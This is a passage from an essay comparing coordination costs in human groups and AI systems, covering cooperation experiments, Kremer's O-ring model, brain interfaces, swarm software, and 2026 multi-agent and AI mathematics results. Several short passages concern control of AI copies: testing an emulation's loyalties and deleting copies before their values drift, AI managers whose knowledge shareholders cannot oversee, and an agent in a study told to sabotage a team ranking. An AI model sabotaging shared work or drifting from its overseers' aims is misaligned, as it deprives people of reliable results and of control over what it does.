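Members of a group can also waste their ability by working against each other. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) examined whether more intelligent people cooperate better. They gave students at the University of Warwick an intelligence test, then invited them back two days later in separate groups of high and low scorers, without telling them why they had been split. In total, 792 people took part, including those in versions of the experiment that sorted people by personality or did not sort them at all.

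In the main version, pairs of students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 48 points in a round if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other earned 12. Each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another, so pairs played four rounds on average before changing partners.

A player who defected gained two points immediately but could lose many more later. Against a partner who cooperated until betrayed and then always defected, a player who always cooperated could expect 192 points over the whole game, compared with 125 for one who always defected.

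High and low scorers cooperated about equally often at first. With experience, the high scorers' cooperation rate rose to between 80 and 90 per cent, while the low scorers' stayed at about 40 per cent. Much of the difference arose because low scorers more often defected just after a round in which both players had cooperated, although none of the strategies the researchers identified made this worthwhile.

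Small differences in reliability have large effects when people interact repeatedly. Two players who each have a 2 per cent chance of lapsing in any round will get through ten rounds without a lapse 67 per cent of the time. If each has a 10 per cent chance, that falls to 12 per cent.

Higher intelligence increased cooperation only in some circumstances. When the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, both groups cooperated little, except in one session of high scorers. Both groups also did about equally well in games where nobody could gain by breaking an agreement. The high scorers' advantage seems to come from giving up a small immediate gain for a larger one later. A researcher tempted to hold back data from a colleague faces much the same choice.

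Agreeable people initially cooperated about 10 percentage points more than disagreeable ones, but most of this difference disappeared with experience. Conscientious people cooperated less, apparently because they were more cautious. An organization that could enhance only one trait might therefore do better to enhance intelligence than agreeableness, at least if its members deal with each other repeatedly.

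The results are less encouraging for an organization that enhances only some of its members. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that people cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they knew each other's intelligence, because higher-scoring players trusted lower-scoring partners less. In a game where the players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, higher-scoring players tried to force the outcome they wanted. In the Warwick experiment, where nobody knew anyone's score, mixed groups had cooperated about as well as groups of high scorers. People in a partly enhanced organization would presumably know which of their colleagues were enhanced, so their situation would be closer to the disclosure experiment.

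These comparisons are all between students, so they can't show whether cooperation would keep improving among people much more able than any student in the experiment.

### Fewer mistakes in long chains

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because cold weather had stiffened one of its thousands of kinds of components, the rubber O-rings that sealed its boosters. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, uses the accident to introduce a model of work in which a mistake in any task can ruin the whole product. He defines a worker's skill, *q*, as the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after the worker has done their task. Leaving out equipment, expected output from *n* tasks is

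output = *nB* × *q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub> × … × *q*<sub>*n*</sub>

where *B* is the output per task if nobody makes a mistake.

Because the workers' skill levels multiply together, a slightly more reliable worker is far more valuable in a long chain than in a short one. The table assumes that each step either succeeds or makes the whole chain fail.

| Chance of getting each step right | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Longest chain with at least an even chance |
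|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 692 steps |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth allows chains about ten times as long. Kremer likewise finds that more capable workers will make products that require more tasks, as when rich countries make aircraft and poor ones make textiles. For enhanced researchers, a longer chain might be a proof or an experiment with hundreds of steps that must all be right.

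In the model, an organization also does better by putting people of similar skill together. Suppose an institute has two projects of 20 steps each and 40 people, half of them 99 per cent reliable and half 95 per cent reliable. If it puts all the more reliable people on one project, it can expect 1.18 successes (0.82 + 0.36). If it splits both groups evenly between the projects, each has a 54 per cent chance of success and the institute can expect only 1.08 successes. A good worker adds more when working with other good workers, because they are less likely to ruin that person's work.

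A few unreliable members can waste much of the benefit of enhancing the others. In one of Kremer's examples, halving everyone's skill at two tasks, such as accounting and machine maintenance, cuts output by 75 per cent even though the other tasks are done as well as before. An institute that enhanced its scientists but not the technicians who maintain its instruments could have this problem.

Kremer assumes that several mediocre workers can't replace one good one in a chain, which makes sense for chefs and quarterbacks. But research groups can often check a step before relying on it. If people get 95 per cent of steps right, and checkers correct nine-tenths of the errors, only 0.5 per cent of steps remain wrong. A chain of 20 steps then succeeds 90 per cent of the time, more often than if people who are 99 per cent reliable did the steps unchecked. Enhancement has its clearest advantage where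 mistakes are hard to notice, or where checkers tend to make the same mistakes as the people they check.

The evidence for the model is indirect. For example, the model is consistent with secretaries earning more at investment banks than at ordinary bank branches, but Kremer concedes that each pattern he cites may have other causes.

### Linking brains

People could also spend less time communicating if thoughts passed directly from one brain to another. Hildt (2019) explains in *Multi-Person Brain-To-Brain Interfaces* that a brain-to-brain interface has two parts. One detects signals in a brain and translates them into computer commands, and the other delivers those commands to a second brain.

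*A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) describes a link between two people who played a computer game together. When one player imagined a movement, the equipment stimulated the part of the other's brain that controls movement.

*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) extended this to three people playing a game like Tetris. Two "senders" could see whether a falling block needed turning to fit a gap. The "receiver", who had to decide whether to turn it, could not see the gap. Each sender answered yes or no by looking at one of two lights that flashed at different rates, which produced different patterns in electrical recordings from the scalp. For a yes, a magnetic pulse to the back of the receiver's head made them see a flash of light, and for a no they saw nothing. The receiver also chose by looking at a flashing light, and the senders then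 had one chance to correct the choice.

Five groups of three played 16 rounds each and averaged 13 right, where guessing would give eight. The software was set to reverse one sender's messages in ten of the rounds, and receivers gradually learned to trust the other sender. These results are an achievement, since the receivers had only the flashes to go on.

It was, however, an extremely slow way to communicate. The receiver's choice reflected about a third of a bit of information from the reliable sender, compared with one bit over a perfect link. Ordinary conversation, at 13 bits a second, conveys a third of a bit in about a fortieth of a second.

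Implants inside the skull are much faster, though still slower than ordinary conversation, which runs at around 150 words a minute. In 2023 two teams in California reported implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. In 2024 another team got about 97 per cent of words right, at roughly 32 words a minute. In 2025 one of the 2023 teams reported a system that produced audible speech almost immediately, at nearly 50 words a minute.

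These devices greatly help people who can't speak, but they would do little for an organization whose members can. They decode the brain's instructions to the mouth, so even a perfect version would hardly be faster than talking. A much faster link would have to transmit the thought itself.

### Why brains cannot simply exchange thoughts

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that sending thoughts directly from one brain to another would be hard because brains have no common format for storing what they know. Two computers can exchange a file because both follow the same standard, but each brain represents complex ideas in its own way, depending on its history. If the pattern of activity that means "inflation" to one economist were copied into another's brain, it would probably mean nothing to the second.

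One person's thoughts would therefore have to be translated for another. An organization of 10,000 people would need about 50 million translations if each pair had its own, but only 10,000 if everyone translated into one shared code. Human languages are already shared codes of this kind, and each person spends years learning to translate their thoughts into one.

Experiments on animals offer some hope of a more direct route. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes a study in which researchers recorded activity from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, while trained rats did a short-term memory task. Playing this activity into the brains of untrained rats improved their performance on the task. Rat brains must therefore have enough in common for a simple signal from one animal to be useful in another. But remembering something for a few seconds is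 far simpler than understanding a theory.

In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues, 2015), two or three monkeys moved one virtual arm together. With three monkeys, each controlled two of the arm's three dimensions, and a computer combined their signals. Over long training, activity in the monkeys' brains became more closely correlated. Again, though, the computer was adding up movements, and none of the monkeys had to understand what another was thinking.

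Bostrom allowed that a brain with a permanent implant might gradually learn to use it, much as children learn a language. Enhanced people might learn faster, and two people linked from childhood might develop a private code richer than speech. Nobody has tried this, and a code that two people took ten years to develop would not help either of them communicate with a new colleague.

Even if people could transmit their words instantly, they would still need time to understand each other. In the earlier example, each pair of colleagues spent half an hour a week together. Suppose ten minutes of that went on getting the words across and twenty on working out what they meant. A perfect link would save the ten minutes. The most productive group size would then rise from about 40 people to about 60, and the group's productive time from 820 hours a week to 1,220. That is a substantial gain, but adding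 people beyond that size would again reduce the group's productive time.

### Conversations among hundreds of people

A cheaper approach is to improve group discussion instead of people's brains. In an essay for Big Think, the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg argues that conversation works best among four to seven people. In larger groups, each person gets less time to speak and waits longer to reply. Splitting a large group into small ones solves this, but then good ideas stay in the group where they arose, and nobody can follow two conversations at once.

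Rosenberg's solution, *conversational swarm intelligence*, puts an AI agent in each small group. The agents pass points between groups, choosing those most likely to challenge what the receiving group thinks. They are meant to relay people's ideas without adding their own. In a swarm of 240 people split into groups of five, each person would listen to four people and one agent instead of 239 people.

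He reports that groups of 35 randomly selected people who answered IQ test questions in this way performed like someone with an IQ of 128. The average individual scored 100, and combining people's separate answers by a conventional "wisdom of the crowd" method gave 115. He adds that the groups consistently beat every member, which would be strong synergy.

Discussion through the software scored 13 points higher than a simpler method of pooling, but this comparison doesn't show that the agents were responsible. Testing that would require other groups of 35 to discuss the same questions in small groups without agents, or small groups to work on their own for the same length of time.

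The claim about the best member is also surprising. If IQ follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 35 random people should score about 131. A swarm scoring 128 could usually beat all of its members only if their scores were less spread out than the general population's. That is possible, but it would mean the swarm's best member was weaker than the best of 35 random people.

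In a more recent study, which Rosenberg calls a preprint, groups of 25 sports fans predicted 50 basketball games against the bookmakers' point spread, a handicap meant to make either result about equally likely. The groups were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the prediction market Polymarket. If that means 31 correct predictions out of 50, coin tosses would do at least as well about 6 per cent of the time. A full season of games would give much stronger evidence.

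Rosenberg founded Unanimous AI, which makes the software, and did the research with colleagues there and at Carnegie Mellon University. His commercial interest makes independent replication more important, especially when the reported effects are this large.

If the method works, it would ease one of the main problems with hierarchies, because software can read everything every group says, while a manager can't. But someone or something still has to decide which remarks to pass on. A good argument for one of the listed answers in an IQ test is fairly easy to recognize, but in research the software might discard a remark whose relevance only someone in another group would see. Better agents would make fewer such mistakes, but more of the organization's judgement would then come from the agents.

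### Ten thousand von Neumanns

The mathematician John von Neumann made major contributions to quantum mechanics, game theory and computer design, and worked on the atomic bomb. Colleagues who were among the best scientists of the twentieth century thought him exceptionally quick. Suppose an organization had ten thousand people as able as he was, each with their own personality and interests.

In a network of enhanced people, almost anyone could lead a laboratory, so the organization could add as many as it liked without putting weaker people in charge. It could also give an important problem to a hundred enhanced people and let each try a different approach. But they would still need strong synergy to solve a problem that none of them could solve alone.

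Networks of enhanced people would also need fewer specialists. Von Neumann did important work in half a dozen fields, so ten such people might cover what now takes fifty. If an enhanced manager could also supervise 22 subordinates instead of seven, the organization would need three levels of hierarchy instead of five, and less information would be lost on the way up.

Enhanced people would make fewer mistakes, but they would still make some. In 1932 von Neumann published an argument that no deeper theory with hidden variables could underlie quantum mechanics. The philosopher Grete Hermann identified a questionable assumption in the argument in 1935, but physicists largely ignored the problem until John Bell drew attention to it in 1966. People as able as von Neumann could have found the flaw much sooner, but they might also have found the assumption as natural as he did.

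Enhanced ability would not stop people from duplicating each other's work, because very able people who hear the same news may well have the same next idea. In 1930 von Neumann heard Kurt Gödel announce his first incompleteness theorem. Within a few months von Neumann had worked out a second theorem that follows from it, then learned that Gödel already had it.

The members would still think at roughly the speed of human brains. Von Neumann could do in minutes what took some colleagues hours, partly because he found shorter methods. Once everyone uses the shortest method, the steps that must be done in sequence are still limited by the speed of human thought.

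Enhanced people's thoughts would remain private too. Spending even three minutes a week with each colleague would take each of them 500 hours, but a week has only 168. Like anyone else, they would have to rely on summaries and written records, and could miss connections as a result.

Rivalry could make this worse. In 1931 von Neumann proved a theorem about the long-run average behavior of physical systems and told George Birkhoff, a leading mathematician at Harvard. Birkhoff soon proved a stronger version and published it first. Sharing the result led to a better theorem, but von Neumann lost some of the credit. Someone in his position might wait to share their next result until their own paper was in print. The Warwick experiment suggests that able people cooperate well when they can see that they benefit from it, so the organization would have to make sure that people gained from sharing,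 for example by rewarding them for results that others built on.

Greater intelligence would not make the members want the same things. After the Second World War, von Neumann favored a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, while Albert Einstein campaigned for a world government. Discussion can correct mistakes about facts, but people who agree on every fact may still rank the outcomes differently. Suppose a third of the members prefer plan A to B and B to C, another third prefer B to C and C to A, and the rest prefer C to A and A to B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Whichever plan the organization chooses, two-thirds of the members would prefer the same alternative.

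## Whether AI systems escape the costs that people pay

Ten thousand copies of von Neumann would have less to argue about than ten thousand different people of his ability, because the copies would start with the same knowledge and aims. Nobody would have to train them. AI systems, unlike people, can be copied, which is one reason to expect them to work together more easily than people do. The case against substituting human organizations for superintelligence depends on this comparison, because coordination problems that AI systems share don't put people at a disadvantage.

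### Faster thought

Yudkowsky's entry on Arbital lists serial speed among the advantages an AI would have over a corporation. Existing systems already write fast. In September 2026 OpenAI set about 10,000 AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, on a single mathematical problem. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, the agents produced roughly 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in 88 hours. That is about 41 tokens a second for each agent, or about twelve times as fast as people speak if a token is three-quarters of a word.

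A model's writing speed is only a rough guide to how fast it thinks, because it may need far more words than a mathematician to take the same step. Its speed advantage also shrinks wherever research has to wait for experiments.

### One larger mind

Arbital also argues that an AI could enlarge a single mind instead of adding minds that have to talk to each other. Parts of one mind can exchange far more information than colleagues can, so a big enough mind might solve problems that no number of smaller ones could.

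Existing models already have an advantage in breadth of knowledge. Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay about companies staffed entirely by AI, remarks that even Llama-7B, a small language model, knows more about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert. This breadth could matter a great deal for insights that require one mind to have all the relevant facts. In the earlier example, someone who knew a tenth of the facts had one chance in ten billion of knowing all ten that an insight needed. A model that knew nine-tenths of them would have about one chance in three. It would still have to notice that the facts fit together, which is a separate ability.

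There is less evidence about depth. Larger and better-trained models have so far solved harder problems than their predecessors, but nobody knows how far this will continue. The claim that a much larger mind could have ideas beyond the reach of any collection of human-sized minds still rests on an argument from principle.

### Exact copies

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) is the fullest early account of what copying would do for an organization. An *emulation* is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one. Shulman defines a *superorganism* as a group of related emulations who are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

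Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. If a worker gets three times as much done in their best hour as in an average one, this would triple output. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the ones that learned most, and delete the rest.

Saved copies would also help with trust. The group could test one emulation's loyalties thoroughly, copy it any number of times, and replace each copy before experience changed its values. Few people would volunteer to be deleted, but Shulman thinks some would accept it because they care more about a cause than about themselves or regard a copy as a continuation of themselves. He cites a survey in which over a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an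 identical one elsewhere.

Deleting copies to keep their values stable also deletes what they have learned, which limits the scheme. A copy that works for a year on a hard problem, for example, learns things that the saved version doesn't know. Shulman allows for saving a new snapshot after a copy has learned something useful, but that snapshot also preserves any change in the copy's values.

Dwarkesh suggests that Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive, who would review every product and answer every customer according to a single plan. He expects this to remove the *principal–agent problem*, in which employees pursue goals other than their employer's. But he concedes that the problem would get worse between the AI managers and the shareholders, who would understand very little of what the managers knew.

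Copying an AI system is routine, since all the agents in a large project can run on the same model. Whether the copies keep the same aims after months of working on different things is much less certain. Copies may also share blind spots. If ten people each have an even chance of missing a flaw, independently of one another, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times, whereas ten copies that reason identically and have the same even chance will all miss it half the time.

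### Passing on what one copy has learned

A human expert needs years to train a successor, but Dwarkesh imagines a central AI that sends out specialized copies of itself and then absorbs what they learn. The copies might exchange their internal representations directly instead of using words, which he thinks would practically end miscommunication. He is "25% sure" that his essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

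His closest existing example is Tesla's driving software, which can learn from the records of millions of drivers. This shows that developers can pool experience from many places, train one model on it, and distribute the improved model. It doesn't show that two copies can merge what each has separately understood about an unsolved problem.

The scheme depends on that step because without it, 30,000 copies of a chief executive would share the same judgement, but each would know only its own part of the company. They would have to write reports for each other, as human managers do. Dwarkesh also mentions that something like words could still be useful, because having to compress a thought into a message can force the sender to work out what matters.

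### When more agents help

Current AI systems usually communicate with each other in text, so researchers can test whether they face coordination costs. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In *independent* teams, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers together. *Centralized* teams had a coordinator, *decentralized* teams discussed the task among themselves, and *hybrid* teams combined the two.

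The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks. Each team of agents had about the same total computing budget as the single agent it was compared with.

| Tasks | Best team compared with a single agent | Worst team compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
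| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, several agents could look for different kinds of information at once, and a centralized team scored 63 per cent on average, compared with 35 per cent for a single agent. The Minecraft tasks required steps that depended on one another. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to make the wall, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

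Coordination increased the number of turns by 58 per cent for independent teams and 515 per cent for hybrid teams, compared with a single agent. Because the budgets were equal, each agent in a team had less left for the task. The study is therefore a good test of whether to divide a fixed amount of thinking among several minds, but a poor test of whether a larger organization can achieve more, since organizations usually grow by adding resources.

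Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent scored above about 45 per cent. If this is a general rule, teams will become less useful as models improve. But the study covered only six kinds of task, so it is hard to separate the effect of a high single-agent score from the effect of the task. For example, single agents scored 57 per cent on the Minecraft tasks, which were also the hardest to divide.

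They also report that independent teams amplified errors 17-fold and centralized teams only about fourfold. These numbers estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused, not the increase in failed tasks. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did.

### Why teams waste their best member

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) asked in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* whether AI teams achieve strong synergy, which they define as matching or beating the best member. In one exercise, teams of four agents ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the Moon. The researchers gave one agent all the expert information and compared the teams' rankings with NASA's. After four rounds of discussion, the teams' errors were 79 per cent larger than those the expert made alone. Telling the teams who the expert was made no clear difference (82 per cent).

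A possible reason appears in the transcripts. In one of them, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use because spacesuits control their own temperature and the crew would be on the sunlit side. Another agent agreed that these were valid points but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more tended to do worse, and teams that deferred to the expert did better. Pappu and colleagues suspect that the agents compromise because developers train models to be agreeable, but they did not test this.

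Among teams of two, four and eight agents, the larger teams did worse relative to their expert. But the same habit kept an agent that was told to sabotage the ranking from doing much damage.

Some of these teams were four copies of one model that differed only in what the researchers had told them. They still failed to use what the expert copy knew, so models that start out identical do not necessarily coordinate well. In older studies that Pappu and colleagues cite, human teams did perform as well as their expert once they knew who the expert was.

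The ranking exercises used cheap models that were already dated. On five sets of exam questions, the researchers used stronger models, and the results were better than the paper's title suggests:

| Question set | Best single model | Team | Team told who was most expert on each question | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
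| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their best member by 6 to 41 per cent, but they define "best member" as whichever model did best on each question. This standard is very demanding, because nobody knows beforehand which model that will be. Compared with the best single model overall, teams were only one or two points behind on three of the sets, and with 100 questions in each, those differences could easily be chance. The gap was large only on MATH-500.

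Teams of models did better than the best single model on four sets of problems when the researchers told them which model was most expert. The researchers identified that model from the models' scores, so a team facing an unsolved problem couldn't get the same help.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) later found another limit, in teams of agents building web applications. The number of tokens each agent used fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. If coordination took no tokens, doubling the number of agents on a fixed project would halve what each one used. Beyond eight, each agent used more, so doubling the team would more than double the total tokens used. Like Brooks's programmers, the agents were spending effort on coordinating with each other. But these figures only count tokens, and a larger team could still be worthwhile if it finished sooner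 or built something better.

The newest models may behave differently. Kim and colleagues report that the relative merits of different teams stayed consistent on newer models they had not used in their analysis, but the models in all their main results are at least a year old. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is much stronger. Better training could probably fix excessive compromise, but it seems less likely to make it possible to divide up work in which each step depends on the one before.

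### Mathematics by one model and by ten thousand agents

By late 2026 AI systems were producing research, mostly in mathematics, as well as answering exam questions. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes how a general-purpose model disproved a longstanding conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model did this without any special system for searching through proofs. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a paper explaining it. This is the clearest case of one model doing something that mathematicians had failed to do.

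By early September OpenAI had announced ten more results. According to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's AI generated the arguments, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. That is poor scholarship, and it makes the results less original than they first appeared. Drawing on recent papers in this way is also roughly what a single mind might do well if it had read an enormous number of them, because it could connect ideas that their authors had not.

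The project with 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit. OpenAI first had nearly 100 agents work on a related problem for about 50 hours. It then assigned the 10,000 to Navier–Stokes, and after 88 hours they had a proof that a breakdown is possible. Another model spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. Nobody outside the company had verified it when it was announced in September, and in October Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* still called it a proposed solution.

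The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* reports that the system put its ten thousand agents into groups that communicated internally. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes, an average of 270 per agent, or one every 20 minutes. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so if each message went to a single agent, more than 90% of the pairs never communicated. The largest AI team so far therefore limited communication much as a large company does.

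Nobody has shown that the agents needed to work together. If each had one chance in 10,000 of finding the proof alone, 10,000 separate attempts would have had a 63 per cent chance of producing it at least once. To find out what the messages added, OpenAI would have to run the same number of agents without letting them exchange messages.

The source of the ideas is also disputed. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the mathematicians are right, the project would look more like Polymath8, in which a large group built on somebody else's breakthrough.

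### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of well-known conjectures, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science.

One model produced all the manuscripts, but it is unclear from OpenAI's account how many copies worked on each. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most followed one fixed procedure and used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions include results on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture. The three hours of computing could have gone into one long line of reasoning or several shorter ones in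 parallel, but either amount is tiny compared with the 880,000 agent-hours that went into Navier–Stokes. Most of the manuscripts apparently did not need a large organization.

Many of the manuscripts may be wrong. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had proofs in Lean. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings, and that OpenAI did not publish its prompts.

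Checking the remaining 719 manuscripts would take about 28 years of work if a specialist needed two weeks for each. Even with Lean proofs, someone needs to confirm that they prove what they are supposed to prove. Some papers are also very hard to read. A mathematician quoted by Information Age said that if a journal had sent him one of them to edit, it would have gone "straight into the bin". When AI systems share their results with people, communication still takes time and effort.

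### Dividing work and being human

Some coordination costs would affect any group of minds, while others come from particular facts about people:

| Cost | Main source | How AI systems change it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must follow one another | Dividing work | Faster thought shortens each step, but extra agents still don't help |
| Details lost in summaries | Dividing work | Remains unless copies can merge what they know |
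| Several workers having the same idea | Dividing work | Probably worse among identical copies |
| Years of training for each new member | Being human | Copies start fully trained |
| Knowledge lost when experts retire | Being human | Developers can save a copy |
| Rivalry and conflicting aims | Mostly being human | Smaller if copies keep the same aims, which nobody has shown over long periods |
| Failure to defer to the best member | Habits and training | Worse so far in AI teams than in human ones |

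Delay comes from both sources. A message that passed through ten links in a hierarchy took ten weeks when managers met their staff once a week. If AI agents passed it on every 20 minutes, as often as the Navier–Stokes agents sent messages, it would arrive in under three and a half hours. It would still need ten steps, and each summary could leave out an important detail.

AI systems therefore avoid many of the problems that come from being human, but few of those that come from dividing work. Their greater advantage may be that they need to divide less of it. People have to share any project that needs more knowledge than one person can learn or more work than one person can do in a lifetime. A single model can draw on many fields, and if it also thinks faster than people, it can finish in a week what would take a person years. An AI developer can often choose between a better model and a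 larger team, and the better model is likely to do better on tasks that can't be divided.
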